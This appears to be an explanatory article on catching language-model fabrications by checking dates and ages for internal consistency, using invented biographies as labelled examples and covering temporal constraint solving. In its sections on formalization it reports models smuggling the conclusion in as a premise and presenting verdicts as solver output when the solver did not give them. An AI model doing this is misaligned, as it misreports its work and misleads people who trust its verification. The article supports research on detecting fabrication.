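# Using internal temporal and biographical consistency to catch model fabrications

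## Fabrications, timelines and checks that use no outside record

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes invent people, careers, court cases and memories and present them as fact. The usual way to expose an invention is to look it up. Where no record exists, or nobody has time to search for one, a more limited test remains: a reader or a program can work out whether the ages, dates and events in the account could all be true together. Take this short life of a woman who never existed:

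> Edith Marlow was born in Leeds in March 1871. She trained as a nurse in London, married the surgeon Thomas Hale in 1898 and ran a ward in a field hospital near Amiens from 1915 to 1917. She died of pneumonia in January 1932, aged 60. She wrote her only book, a memoir of the hospital, over the summer of 1935.

A reader who has never heard of Marlow can find the error by putting the events in order. She marries at 26 or 27, serves in France in her mid-forties and dies at 60, which agrees with her dates of birth and death. But according to the account, she also wrote a book more than three years after she died. That is impossible, so something in the account is false, though it could be either the date of her death or the date of the book. If the last sentence had said that the memoir *appeared* in 1935, there would be no contradiction, because publishers often bring out books after their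 authors have died.

### False accounts and contradictory accounts

If 1935 is changed to 1925, the biography passes every test of this kind, but Marlow is still imaginary. A fabrication is content that a model invents and presents as fact, whether or not it contradicts itself. The corrected biography would be a coherent fabrication, meaning an invented account whose parts are all compatible. Conversely, an otherwise accurate biography can contradict itself because of one mistyped year, even though nobody made anything up.

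Researchers use different terms for false output and define them differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, point out that the common term, "hallucination", has no agreed definition. They cite an earlier study in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication". Others favour "confabulation", a clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. Definitions of "fabrication" also vary. In the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), "factual fabrication" covers any response that cannot be verified with real-world information. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, compared 366 entries of a machine-written autobiography with documents about her own life, and used "fabricated" only for the 19 entries that the documents contradicted. The survey's broader definition would also include the 227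 entries she rated as invented scenes in real settings.

Most attempts to classify these errors distinguish false statements from contradictory ones. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines hallucination as output that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives as an example of a contradiction a summary that puts a person's birth in 1980 and later in 1975. Its example of a factual error is the statement that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. Anyone who reads the whole summary can see the contradiction, but rereading the Murakami statement won't reveal the error, because a living novelist could have won the prize that year.

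Much of this literature deals with summaries, where the model works from a source document. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) states that contradictions of the source are often easier to detect than false additions, which often require outside knowledge. A wholly invented biography has no source document, so it can conflict only with itself and with general knowledge about the world.

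### What a life story has to satisfy

Designers of genealogy databases have had to write down rules that any person's life should satisfy. Mancas and Mancas (2026), in *Translating database mathematical schemes into relational database software applications with MatBase*, list such rules for a database of rulers and their families. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, used a similar list to find inconsistencies in long machine-written stories. Their written instructions to a language model had separate headings for errors of date, duration, place, cause and knowledge. The two lists overlap considerably and together cover seven kinds of constraint.

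- Order. Birth comes before everything a person does, and death comes after it. The genealogy rules forbid anyone to marry, divorce or reign before being born or after dying. Marlow's memoir breaks a rule of this kind.
- Arithmetic. A birth year and a calendar year fix a person's age to within a year. Someone born in 1871 turns 27 in 1898, so a text that makes Marlow a bride of 31 has miscounted.
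- Duration. Activities take time, and the stated lengths have to fit between the stated dates. A nurse who qualified in 1895 cannot have twenty years on the wards behind her in 1898.
- Lifespan. If Marlow gave an interview in 2015, she gave it at 143 or 144.
- Being in one place at a time. Marlow cannot be on night duty near Amiens and at a dinner in Leeds on the same evening.
- Cause before effect. She cannot receive a medal in 1912 for what she did at the hospital in 1915.
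- Knowledge available at the time. A diary entry of 1916 cannot complain about a shortage of penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928.

Many of the rules compare the dates of two people. In the database of rulers, husband and wife must both have been alive at the same time, a mother must be alive when her child is born, and a killer must be alive when the victim dies. *PaTeCon* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2023), a program that looks for conflicting dates in large databases, includes a rule that a person receives a doctorate after their doctoral adviser has finished their own education. Rules like these make long accounts easier to test than short ones, because each named relative, teacher or employer adds dates that have to fit.

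### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a rule with no exceptions, such as "nobody acts after dying." A soft constraint usually holds, such as "people do not earn doctorates at fifteen." An account that breaks a hard constraint is at least partly false. One that breaks a soft constraint is worth checking again, though it may describe an unusual life.

A limit on lifespan can be hard to set. Diana Mancas (2023), in *On Enforcing Database Constraints Using MS VBA Event-Driven Procedures and SQL Server*, describes a genealogy program that always rejects a death dated before the birth but treats the maximum lifespan as an adjustable setting. When a living person in the database grows older than the setting allows, the program raises the limit and displays a notice. The choice of limit is also partly a matter of judgment. The 2026 rules for rulers cap a life at 140 years, whereas Christian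 Mancas (2024), in *The (Elementary) Mathematical Data Model Revisited*, sets the cap at 160. Both figures are well above any documented human age, so a breach of either is safe to treat as an error. A cap of 105 would catch more fabrications but would also wrongly flag some real people.

Rules that sound absolute often have exceptions. A rule that both parents must be alive when a child is born fails if the father dies during the pregnancy, so the rules for rulers allow him to have been dead for up to a year. Chen and colleagues found a similar error in other researchers' earlier rules, one of which said that no athlete belongs to two sports teams at once. Footballers who play for both a club and their country break that rule. Annotators judged that three of the twelve hand-written rules in that earlier set had obvious exceptions, and the set flagged about a tenth of the combinations of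 facts it examined. Experts wrote those rules, so a program that makes up its own as it reads could easily do worse.

Chen and colleagues instead let the data show how firm a rule is. Their program counts the people or organisations in the database that obey a candidate rule and those that break it, and computes

confidence = obeying / (obeying + breaking).

The program does not count cases with missing or vague dates for or against a constraint. If one event is dated January 2022 and another only "2022", it marks their order as unknown. A generated biography calls for the same caution, since most of its dates will give only the year. The score is a reasonable measure of how soft a constraint is, but databases contain mistakes, so even a rule without real exceptions can score a little below 1.

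Software often fails to apply even the simplest of these rules. When Christian Mancas tried seven popular family-tree programs, all seven let the user record a person as born after their death, though three showed warnings for some impossible entries.

### Three meanings of "without ground truth"

Ground truth is the engineers' term for the known right answers used to judge a result. An external check compares a claim with a record of the particular person or event, as Renze did with her memoirs and transcripts. An internal check uses no such record. It can reject impossible or implausible claims, but it cannot confirm a fact. Christian Mancas gives the example of Queen Elizabeth II's height at her death. Software can require a figure between 40 and 275 centimetres, but only a handful of people know the right one.

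Papers that describe a method as working "without ground truth" can mean three different things by it.

In the strictest sense, a check that uses no outside record compares the text's statements with one another, using only arithmetic and the meanings of words. For example, "dead" means that a person can no longer act. Such a check can catch the contradiction in one of the machine-written stories in *Lost in Stories*, where a hospital file names a patient as Michael Johnson and an identity card names him as Robert Wilson.

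A looser meaning adds general knowledge: how long people live, how old nurses are when they qualify, when telephones existed. In another of the stories, a lady in Victorian London takes out her iPhone. Nothing else in the story contradicts this, so only a reader who knows roughly when the iPhone came on sale can see the error. General knowledge differs from a record because it applies to every life, not to a particular one. A checker can easily start using records by accident. *Wikidata Constraints on MARS (Extended Technical Report)* (2020) includes a "contemporary constraint", which compares the dates of two linked people or things. Suppose a text claims that Marlow discussed her work with Marie Curie in 1935. The check is internal if the text also says that Curie died in 1934, but external if the checker has to look that year up, because it then relies on a record of a particular person.

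Under the remaining meaning, the checker can use further answers from the same model. The checker asks about Marlow's wedding again, in different words or in a new conversation, and sees whether the year changes. Kim and colleagues put each question to a model in different wordings, about ten of which are enough for stable results, and separate the errors that at least one rewording corrects from those that persist in every wording. This sorting requires knowing the right answer in advance. Without it, a checker can see only whether the answers agree, and a model that gives the same false answer every time will pass. The checker also has to compare the claims rather than the phrasing. In Kim and colleagues' tests with Llama models, answers under different randomness settings matched word for word only 34% of the time, while the resulting labels matched 85% of the time.

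The kinds of evidence on this subject rely on different information. Benchmarks of temporal reasoning mostly test whether a model can reason about a set of dated events from the text alone. Experiments with planted contradictions, tests of whether models notice errors in their own output, and error counts in generated stories also draw on general knowledge, since a model acting as judge uses its own knowledge even if the researchers don't want it to. Repeated questioning uses further answers. Audits such as Renze's are external checks, which are needed to measure how much the internal ones miss. Experiments in general also need an answer key to measure how well a check works, even if the check itself uses no ground truth.

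### Recall, precision and base rate

Evaluating a check involves three numbers. Recall is the share of errors or fabrications that the check finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The base rate is the share of examined texts that contain what the check is meant to find, and it doesn't depend on how well the check works.

Li and colleagues tested a checker that runs on OpenAI's o4-mini on 200 stories in which another model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, had planted errors, including 200 errors of time. The checker raised 147 alarms about time, and 120 of them matched a planted error, so recall was 60% (120/200) and precision was 82% (120/147). The stories averaged one planted time error each, a far higher rate than in ordinary text. The first row of the table shows the measured result. The other two rows show calculated results if fewer of the 200 stories contained an error,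 with recall and the number of false alarms unchanged.

| Stories with a time error (of 200) | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (measured) | 120 | 80 | 27 | 60% | 82% |
| 100 (calculated) | 60 | 40 | 27 | 60% | 69% |
| 10 (calculated) | 6 | 4 | 27 | 60% | 18% |

In the bottom row, the check is as sensitive as before, but more than four in five alarms are false. The calculation probably overstates this share. On stories by GPT-5 with reasoning, the same checker reported only 0.09 errors of all kinds per story, or about 18 per 200 stories, which is fewer than the 27 false alarms assumed here for time errors alone. Either the false-alarm rate varies with the text, or some of the 27 were real, unplanted errors by Qwen that the answer key counted as false alarms. Even so, an alarm is less likely to be correct when errors are rarer.

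Recall also depends on which errors are counted. The 60% figure is recall for planted contradictions. A check that found every contradiction would still miss every fabrication that is internally consistent. If one invented biography in twenty contradicted itself, such a check would have 100% recall for contradictions but 5% for fabrications.

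## How a set of dates is tested for contradictions

Edith Marlow's biography fails on two dates, her death in 1932 and her memoir of 1935, and a reader who compares them will see the error. A contradiction that depends on more statements is easier to miss. Here is another invented life:

> Daniel Roth was born in 1931 and went to university at 17. He took his degree after four years and his doctorate six years later. His supervisor, Helen Voss, signed the doctorate. She died in 1956.

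Any two of these statements are compatible. Many people born in 1931 had teachers who died in 1956, and a doctorate six years after a first degree is ordinary. But together, the statements imply that Roth was at university in 1948, got his degree in 1952 and got his doctorate in 1958, two years after Voss died. Removing any one statement resolves the contradiction. A contradiction that appears only when three or more statements are combined is called a multi-hop contradiction.

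A set of dated claims is satisfiable when at least one timeline makes all of them true. Computer scientists developed tests for this long before language models existed, because scheduling and planning programs needed them.

### Bounds on the time between events

Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, set out the basic method under the name "simple temporal problem". Each event is a variable, X, whose value is the time at which it happens. Each claim sets a smallest and a largest gap between two events:

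a ≤ X_j − X_i ≤ b

A calendar date takes the same form because it is the gap between an event and a fixed starting point (here, the year 0). A program then splits each claim into two upper limits, X_j − X_i ≤ b and X_i − X_j ≤ −a. For example, "at least six years later" becomes "the earlier date minus the later date is at most −6".

The contradiction in Roth's life involves six such limits:

| Statement | Limit | Weight |
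|---|---|---|
| Voss died in 1956 | death − year 0 ≤ 1956 | 1956 |
| She signed the doctorate, so she was alive | doctorate − death ≤ 0 | 0 |
| The doctorate came six years after the degree | degree − doctorate ≤ −6 | −6 |
| The degree took four years | entry − degree ≤ −4 | −4 |
| He entered university at 17 | birth − entry ≤ −17 | −17 |
| He was born in 1931 | year 0 − birth ≤ −1931 | −1931 |

In the middle column, each event appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left-hand sides add up to 0. The right-hand sides add up to 1956 − 6 − 4 − 17 − 1931 = −2. Since 0 ≤ −2 is false, no timeline fits.

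To find such sums automatically, a program treats the events as points and each limit X_j − X_i ≤ w as an arrow from i to j with weight w. The six limits above form a cycle that runs from the year 0 to Voss's death, then back through the doctorate, the degree, the entry to university and the birth to the year 0. Dechter and colleagues give a theorem from earlier work that the claims can all hold together if and only if no cycle has a negative total weight. The sum above illustrates one half of the proof. For the other half, suppose that no cycle is negative. Then every event has a shortest route from the year 0, and the length of that route can serve as the event's date. These dates satisfy every limit, because the route to event i followed by the arrow from i to j cannot be shorter than the shortest route to j. They place each event as late as the claims allow, and a similar calculation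 gives the earliest dates.

If Voss died in 1959 instead, the cycle adds up to +1. Roth enters university in 1948, graduates in 1952 and receives his doctorate in 1958. The story passes the test, although Roth is still invented.

A computer can test a biography with 50 events in a fraction of a second. The test uses a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of events, so 50 events require about 125,000 elementary steps.

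Claims that include alternatives are harder to test. In an example from the same paper, John takes 30 to 40 minutes to get to work by car or at least 60 by bus. Fred takes 20 to 30 minutes if he drives or 40 to 50 if he shares a car. John left home between 7:10 and 7:20, Fred reached work between 8:00 and 8:10, and John arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home. Each of the four combinations of transport is a simple temporal problem, and all have a solution except the one in which John takes the bus and Fred shares a car. In that case, John would arrive at 8:10 at the earliest, so Fred would leave no earlier than 7:50 and arrive no earlier than 8:30, 20 minutes too late.

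Each two-way choice doubles the number of combinations, so ten choices give 1,024 problems to check. The general problem is NP-hard, and the running time of every known method that solves all cases can grow exponentially. This hardly matters for most biographies, because they contain few such choices and a program can abandon a combination as soon as part of it fails.

### Periods without dates

Many texts put events in order without dating them. Allen (1983), in *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals*, gives the example of finding a letter "while John was away", and argues that many events have no precise date at all. His method compares periods rather than moments. Two periods, X and Y, can stand in seven basic relations:

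| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X before Y | X ends before Y starts | Marlow's training; the First World War |
| X meets Y | Y starts at the moment X ends | her engagement; her marriage |
| X overlaps Y | X starts first and ends first, but Y starts before X ends | the Victorian era; her life |
| X during Y | X starts later than Y and ends earlier | her work near Amiens; the war |
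| X starts Y | they start together and X ends first | her first year of training; her training |
| X finishes Y | X starts later and they end together | her last illness; her life |
| X equals Y | they start and end together | her marriage to Hale; his marriage to her |

Each of the first six has an inverse, such as "Y after X", which makes 13 relations in all. Exactly one of them holds between any two periods.

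Composition derives a new relation from two known ones. If Marlow's work near Amiens fell during the war, and the war came before her retirement, then her work came before her retirement. Composition often leaves several possibilities. If X overlaps Y and Y overlaps Z, then X may be before Z, meet it or overlap it. Allen's procedure lists the possible relations for each pair of periods and crosses off those that composition rules out, repeating this until nothing changes. If any list becomes empty, the text contradicts itself.

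However, the procedure looks at only three periods at a time, and Allen showed that it can miss consequences that involve more. Dechter and colleagues describe a similar failure for dates, which can be illustrated with books. Suppose an author is said to have published four novels from 1950 to 1952, no two in the same year. This is impossible, but a check of every group of three novels finds no error because any three can be given different years.

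Probably no quick procedure can catch every contradiction. Vilain, Kautz and van Beek proved in *Constraint Propagation Algorithms for Temporal Reasoning* that testing statements about periods for contradictions is NP-hard in general. They did this by turning a well-known type of logic puzzle into statements about periods. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three yes-or-no statements to be true. Each yes-or-no statement becomes a period that falls before a fixed reference period if the statement is false and after it if the statement is true. Only two of the three periods in any condition can fit before the reference period, so at least one must fall after it. A program that could quickly test any set of statements about periods could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle, and nobody knows how to do that.

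The difficulty comes from statements such as "X is before or after Y". A single relation from the table is just a set of comparisons between start and end points, and Vilain and colleagues showed that a program can test these quickly. In *Reasoning about Temporal Relations*, Nebel and Bürckert identified the largest class of statements that includes all 13 relations and can still be tested quickly. Within that class, Allen's procedure always detects when a set of statements cannot all be true. Most sentences in a biography belong to the class. The rule that nobody can be in two places at once falls outside it if the text doesn't date the stays, because two stays in different cities must not overlap but either could have come first.

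People also make mistakes when they write such relations down. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 360 short narratives and labelled the relation between every two events. They then converted the labels into comparisons of start and end points and looked for cycles. In 32 narratives, the labels could not all be true. Each time, the annotators had labelled one event as meeting a second, the second as meeting a third, and the first as also meeting the third, although the first must come before the third. Language models are less reliable at this task, and the best of the five in the study was right on about three quarters of the pairs it answered.

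### From prose to a list of conflicting statements

A solver, the program that searches for a timeline, takes limits or relations as input, not sentences. An automatic checker therefore has to extract the events, identify who took part, turn vague dates into ranges, add background rules, run the solver and report the conflicting statements. Some checkers skip the solver and use a model to look for conflicts directly, as Li and colleagues did with long stories.

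Language models now often do the extraction. In *Critical Confabulation* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model reads every document that mentions a person and lists the events in order, each in one sentence with citations to the documents. A reader can use the citations to find the statements behind an alarm. The researchers found the timelines mostly complete when the prompt asked for at least one event from every substantial group of mentions. A mostly complete timeline may still not be enough to catch a multi-hop contradiction. If the extractor records Roth's doctorate and Voss's death but not her signature, nothing connects the two dates and the story passes. Extraction can also cause false alarms, for instance when a model records a planned event as one that took place.

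The next step is to decide which names and pronouns refer to the same person. *TimelineAgent* (2026), which builds timelines from several documents, prompts the model to match aliases and work out who each expression refers to. Suppose that "H. Voss" signed Roth's doctorate and "Helen" died in 1956. A checker that treats them as two people will miss the contradiction if they are the same person, but one that merges them will raise a false alarm if "H. Voss" was Helen's brother Heinrich.

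*TimelineAgent* requires each date as a year, month and day, with a row of Xs if the date is unknown. This placeholder discards partial information, such as "soon after the war", that a solver could have used as a range. Making dates too exact is also a mistake. "Born in 1931" covers a whole year, and "at 17" covers the time up to an eighteenth birthday. With these ranges, Roth's doctorate could date from the first days of 1958 and Voss could have died as late as the last day of 1956, so the gap between the two events shrinks from two years to about one.

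The gap shrinks further if the durations are approximate. A student who started in October 1948 and graduated in June 1952 took "four years", and a doctorate in December 1957 came roughly "six years later". Voss would still have been dead for almost a year. But if she had died at the end of December 1957, whole-year arithmetic would give −1, a false alarm, because she could have signed. A careful checker therefore allows for rounding in each number and treats a one-year contradiction as weak.

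### Background rules

Unless someone adds the rule that dead people do not sign documents, the solver treats Voss's death and her signature as unrelated events and accepts them in any order. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) met the same problem with contracts in *Know Your Limits*. They took pairs of statements from an existing dataset and relabelled them by strict logic, under which two statements contradict each other only if the statements alone rule out both being true. Eighteen pairs that the dataset had labelled as contradictions became neutral, as did 71 pairs in which one statement had supposedly followed from the other. The two annotators had training in formal logic but agreed on only 81% of the labels, mostly because they differed over whether a conclusion needed an unstated assumption.

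Soft constraints need different treatment from hard ones. For *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) generated 627 imaginary women, each with an age, a level of education and a reproductive history, to test how language models answer a questionnaire about abortion stigma. Their program excluded combinations they considered impossible, such as a woman aged 15 to 18 whose abortion was at least ten years ago. It allowed combinations that were merely rare for teenagers, but limited how often they could occur. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, then flagged further odd cases, and the researchers decided what to do about them.

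Age and education could be handled in the same way. One 17-year-old graduate among 627 people is believable, but 50 are not. Such a cap could expose a model that produces hundreds of improbable careers, but it is no use for a single biography. In that case, a checker can run the solver twice, first with only the hard constraints and then with the soft ones added.

Suppose Roth's story left out his age when he entered university. It would pass the hard constraints, because he could have started at 15, graduated at 19 and received his doctorate in 1956, before Voss died. The second run adds the soft constraint that nobody enters university before 16. The cycle then sums to 1956 − 1931 − 16 − 4 − 6 = −1, so this run fails. The checker should report an unusual life rather than an impossible one.

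### Reporting the conflict

A contradiction report is more useful if it lists the statements responsible, which are the ones behind the limits in the negative cycle. As long as the cycle passes through each event only once, removing any one of its limits allows the rest to hold together. In Roth's case, the report would list his birth, his age at entry, the two durations, the signature, Voss's death, and the rule that a person must be alive to sign. It would leave out the rest of the biography, such as his marriage and the title of his thesis.

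The list shows that at least one of its members is wrong, but not which one. If the text contains several contradictions, the first cycle the program finds covers only one of them, so the checker has to run again after each correction. If the faulty member is a background rule or an extraction error, the biography may be correct, so the report should quote the original sentences beside the limits derived from them.

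### Errors when a model writes for the solver

Many systems ask a language model to translate the prose into code or formulas for a solver. The solver's answer is correct for those formulas, but the formulas may not match the text. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes code that fails to run, which makes the problem obvious, from code that runs but has the wrong meaning.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, studied the less obvious errors. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025. The models had to translate each problem into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and then prove or disprove the conclusion. When the models did both tasks in one pass, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of their output. Most of the wrong answers had faithful translations, but some did not. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a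 design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the model used as a judge did not flag the change.

The two models failed differently when the researchers separated translation from proof. GPT-5 added premises during the proof in 107 cases, and in more than half of the cases the researchers classified, the added premise was the conclusion it was meant to prove. The researchers could detect this by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 more often mistranslated the original premises, which the comparison could not detect because the result was internally consistent.

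Several of the errors they list would affect a date checker. If the translation leaves out a statement, the checker can miss a real contradiction. If it reverses "before" or attaches a date to the wrong person, it can hide a contradiction or create one. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) reports similar problems in verifying computer programs. The translating model sometimes dropped a condition established earlier, and a bad translation could make a correct step look wrong.

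A model can also misreport the verdict. Wang and colleagues tested five models on contracts: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model translated the text into formulas. The researchers ran the formulas through the solver Z3, and separately prompted each model to work out Z3's verdict itself. All five sometimes gave verdicts that Z3 did not give and presented them as the result of formal reasoning. The researchers call this "scope laundering".

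The models' own verdicts still matched the human labels more often than Z3's did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for Z3 using its formulas. Qwen2.5-72B was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Z3. Wang and colleagues attribute this to assumptions that the models filled in but the formulas lacked. With the formulas from all five models, Z3 missed contradictions more often than it reported false ones. These results come from contract clauses, which are much harder to put into formulas than ages and dates, so checking a biography would probably produce fewer errors.

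Dates also allow a simpler design, in which a model fills in a table of people, events and date ranges, and an ordinary program turns the table into limits on the dates, tests them for contradictions and prints the verdict. The model doesn't write solver code or restate the verdict. It can still misread the text, but a person can check the table against the original line by line.

### Drowzee and the source of its facts

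*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes Drowzee, a tool that tests language models using formal reasoning about time. Drowzee writes questions in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "this happens at some point within 40 years" or "this holds throughout the next decade". It then translates them into Prolog, a programming language in which the user states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows.

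For example, Drowzee can test whether any part of the Victorian era, which lasted from 1837 to 1901, falls within the 40 years after 1800. It works out every starting year for which the answer would be yes. The earliest is 1837 − 40 = 1797, and the latest is 1901, when the era was still under way. Since 1800 falls in that range, the answer is yes. A stricter test is whether the era covers the whole period from 30 to 50 years after the starting year. That range runs from 1837 − 30 = 1807 to 1901 − 50 = 1851, so the answer for 1800 is no.

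Questions can also combine the two facts. Dickens was alive during the Victorian era in the years the two periods share, 1837 to 1870. A harder question is in which years one could say that Dickens would stay alive until some moment in the Victorian era 10 to 20 years later. Drowzee first finds when that later moment could fall, 1837 to 1871, and then counts back 10 to 20 years to get 1817 to 1861. Li, Song and colleagues prove that their rules give exactly the right years for any question in the notation, provided that the facts are right. Their version's smallest unit is a year, so it would accept a claim that Dickens gave a public reading in December 1870, six months after his death.

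Drowzee takes facts from Wikipedia and similar databases, uses them to generate questions with known answers, and compares a language model's replies with those answers. It is therefore an external check, even though its reasoning about time is purely logical. Li, Song and colleagues tested nine models and found that they answered between 16.7% and 39.2% of the questions about time incorrectly. The questions were designed to be difficult, and these error rates don't measure how often a model contradicts itself in free writing.

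The same rules could serve as an internal check if the facts came from the text being checked. Drowzee needs a start and an end year for each event, so it would suit a biography full of dates better than Roth's, where most of the dates have to be worked out. Such a check could catch one of the wrong answers in the paper. Li, Song and colleagues asked Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, whether the original *Ben 10* television series aired between one and three years after 2000. The model answered yes, on the grounds that the series ran from December 2005 to April 2008, which "clearly falls within" 2001 to 2003. The series dates were correct, and a program could have rejected the answer without consulting Wikipedia, by comparing the years it contained.

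## What a contradiction, or the lack of one, shows about truth

If Helen Voss is said to have died in 1956 and to have signed Daniel Roth's doctorate in 1958, the claims contradict each other, so at least one is false. A consistent timeline could still be fabricated, because consistency shows only that somebody could have lived such a life.

A contradiction doesn't show which claim is false. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that forecasts football results. If the model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, but the numbers alone don't show which.

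A contradiction narrows the search for a false statement more when it involves fewer statements. Suppose each statement in a biography has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. If a reader learns that at least one of two statements is false, the chance that each is false rises to 0.05 / (1 − 0.95²), or 51%. The contradiction about Roth involves six statements, so the same calculation gives 0.05 / (1 − 0.95⁶), or 19%. Any one of those six statements is therefore still probably true.

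When claims violate a hard constraint, the only way to reconcile them is to withdraw or reinterpret one. When they violate a soft constraint, adding another claim can be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of Tweety, whose being a bird fits badly with being unable to fly until we learn from a third source that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, a doctorate at fifteen looks wrong until we read in the biography that its subject was a famous prodigy. This explanation gives the claim some support if it comes from a separate source, but a model that invented the doctorate could just as easily invent the explanation.

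### How the writer chose the dates

The share of fabrications a check can catch depends on how the writer made them up. Suppose the doctorate is fixed at 1958 and a careless writer picks the year of the supervisor's death at random from 1940 to 1979. Eighteen of those 40 years come before 1958, so the check finds a contradiction 45% of the time. With three independent constraints like this, a fabrication passes all three 17% of the time (0.55³), and the check catches the other 83%.

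The constraints are independent only if the writer chose the dates separately. Suppose the biography adds that Voss wrote Roth a reference in 1955 and came to his wedding in 1957. Any year of death that contradicts either claim also contradicts the 1958 signature, so the check now tests three constraints but still catches only 45%.

If a writer invents a year of death for somebody who was supervising a doctoral student in 1958, and picks it at random from 1955 to 1994, only three of the 40 years contradict the earlier date. A writer who checks the earlier date and picks a later year never creates a contradiction. Language models probably fall somewhere between these extremes, since they have the earlier text available when they produce each new date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compares them to students who bluff in an exam, and argues that benchmarks encourage this by penalising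 admissions of uncertainty. A plausible guess at the supervisor's year of death would usually be later than 1958.

Vague dates also weaken the check, because a solver can report a contradiction only if no date within the stated ranges fits. If the text gives only the decade of Voss's death, "the 1950s" could mean 1958 or 1959, which fit the doctorate, so only a death in the 1940s would contradict it. If the doctorate's date is vague too ("some years after the war"), even a death in the 1940s may fit.

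| How the writer picks and states the year of death | Years that clash (of 40) | Caught by one constraint | Caught by three independent constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from 1940–1979, exact year | 18 | 45% | 83% |
| At random from 1940–1979, decade only | 10 | 25% | 58% |
| At random from 1955–1994, exact year | 3 | 7.5% | 21% |
| To fit the doctorate | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A checker can test a biography with forty precise dates far more thoroughly than one with four. The sentence "She trained in London, married a surgeon and later nursed in France" has no dates or ages to compare, so finding no contradiction in it is almost no evidence that it is true.

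### How much an alarm should change a reader's mind

Suppose that 30% of accounts are fabricated, and that a check flags 10% of the fabricated accounts and 2% of the true ones. "True" here covers any account that nobody invented, even if it contains a mistyped year. Out of 1,000 accounts, the check flags 30 of the 300 fabricated ones and 14 of the 700 true ones. A flag therefore raises the probability of fabrication from 30% to 30/44, or about 68%.

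The other 956 accounts pass, and 270 of them are fabricated. Passing the check lowers the probability that an account is fabricated only to 270/956, or about 28%. A pass therefore offers little reassurance, because the check misses nine in ten fabrications.

Catching more fabrications would make the absence of an alarm more informative. If the check caught half of them instead of a tenth, the absence of an alarm would lower the probability of fabrication to 18%. Reducing false alarms would make an alarm more informative. If the check raised them on 0.5% of true accounts instead of 2%, an alarm would raise the probability of fabrication to 90%. Using only hard constraints is meant to reduce false alarms. Fluri and colleagues likewise mainly used rules that always hold, so that every violation was a real error, and accepted that they would find fewer errors.

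### True lives that look impossible

Real people can fail a date check when the checker applies the wrong rule. George Washington was born on 11 February 1731 by the calendar then used in Virginia, and on 22 February 1732 by the one that replaced it. In 1752, Britain and its colonies moved the start of the year from 25 March to 1 January and dropped eleven days. A biography that mixes the two systems can appear to get his age wrong. Similarly, a letter that left Paris on 10 March in the 1720s could reach London on 4 March, because France had already changed its calendar.

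Ages also depend on the counting convention. By the traditional Korean count, a baby is one at birth and gains a year every New Year's Day, so a child born on 31 December turns two the next day. A checker that assumes the Western count will flag ages in a correct Korean biography that uses the traditional count as one or two years too high.

Some biographical events can happen after a person's death. Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, died in September 1961, and the Nobel committee awarded him the Peace Prize the following month. Universities also give posthumous degrees. An earlier death therefore rules out "gave an acceptance speech" but not "received a prize". The rule against doctorates at fifteen also has to allow exceptions, since Karl Witte, born in 1800, took a doctorate at Giessen at 13.

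A checker has to treat fiction differently. The narrator of Machado de Assis's novel *The Posthumous Memoirs of Brás Cubas* writes his memoirs after his death, which Marlow could not do. Many other novels tell events out of order, so a checker has to use the dates in the story, not the order of the chapters.

A copying error can put a real contradiction in an account of a real person. If changing one digit, such as 1877 to 1871, would make the whole timeline consistent, a copying error is a good explanation.

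A checker can avoid some of these false alarms by allowing a margin, often while missing few additional errors. In the example of the careless writer, a margin of one year means that 17 of the 40 years clash instead of 18. But that margin won't help with a posthumous award given twenty years after the person's death, so the checker also needs to know which events require the person to be alive.

### Coherence as evidence of truth

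Philosophers have long argued about whether claims that fit together are more likely to be true. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs. The encyclopedia entry describes two traditional objections to this view. A system of beliefs can fit together perfectly without any contact with the world, and many such systems exist that disagree with each other. Marlow's biography is consistent whether it dates her only book to 1925 or 1926, but at most one of those dates can be right.

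In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis explained why agreement between unreliable witnesses can still be strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose Voss could have died in any of 40 years, all equally likely. Each witness knows the right year half the time and otherwise names one of the 40 at random. A witness names the true year with probability 0.5 + 0.5/40 = 0.5125, and any particular wrong year with probability 0.5/40 = 0.0125. Each report of 1956 therefore multiplies the odds that she died in 1956 by 0.5125/0.0125 = 41.

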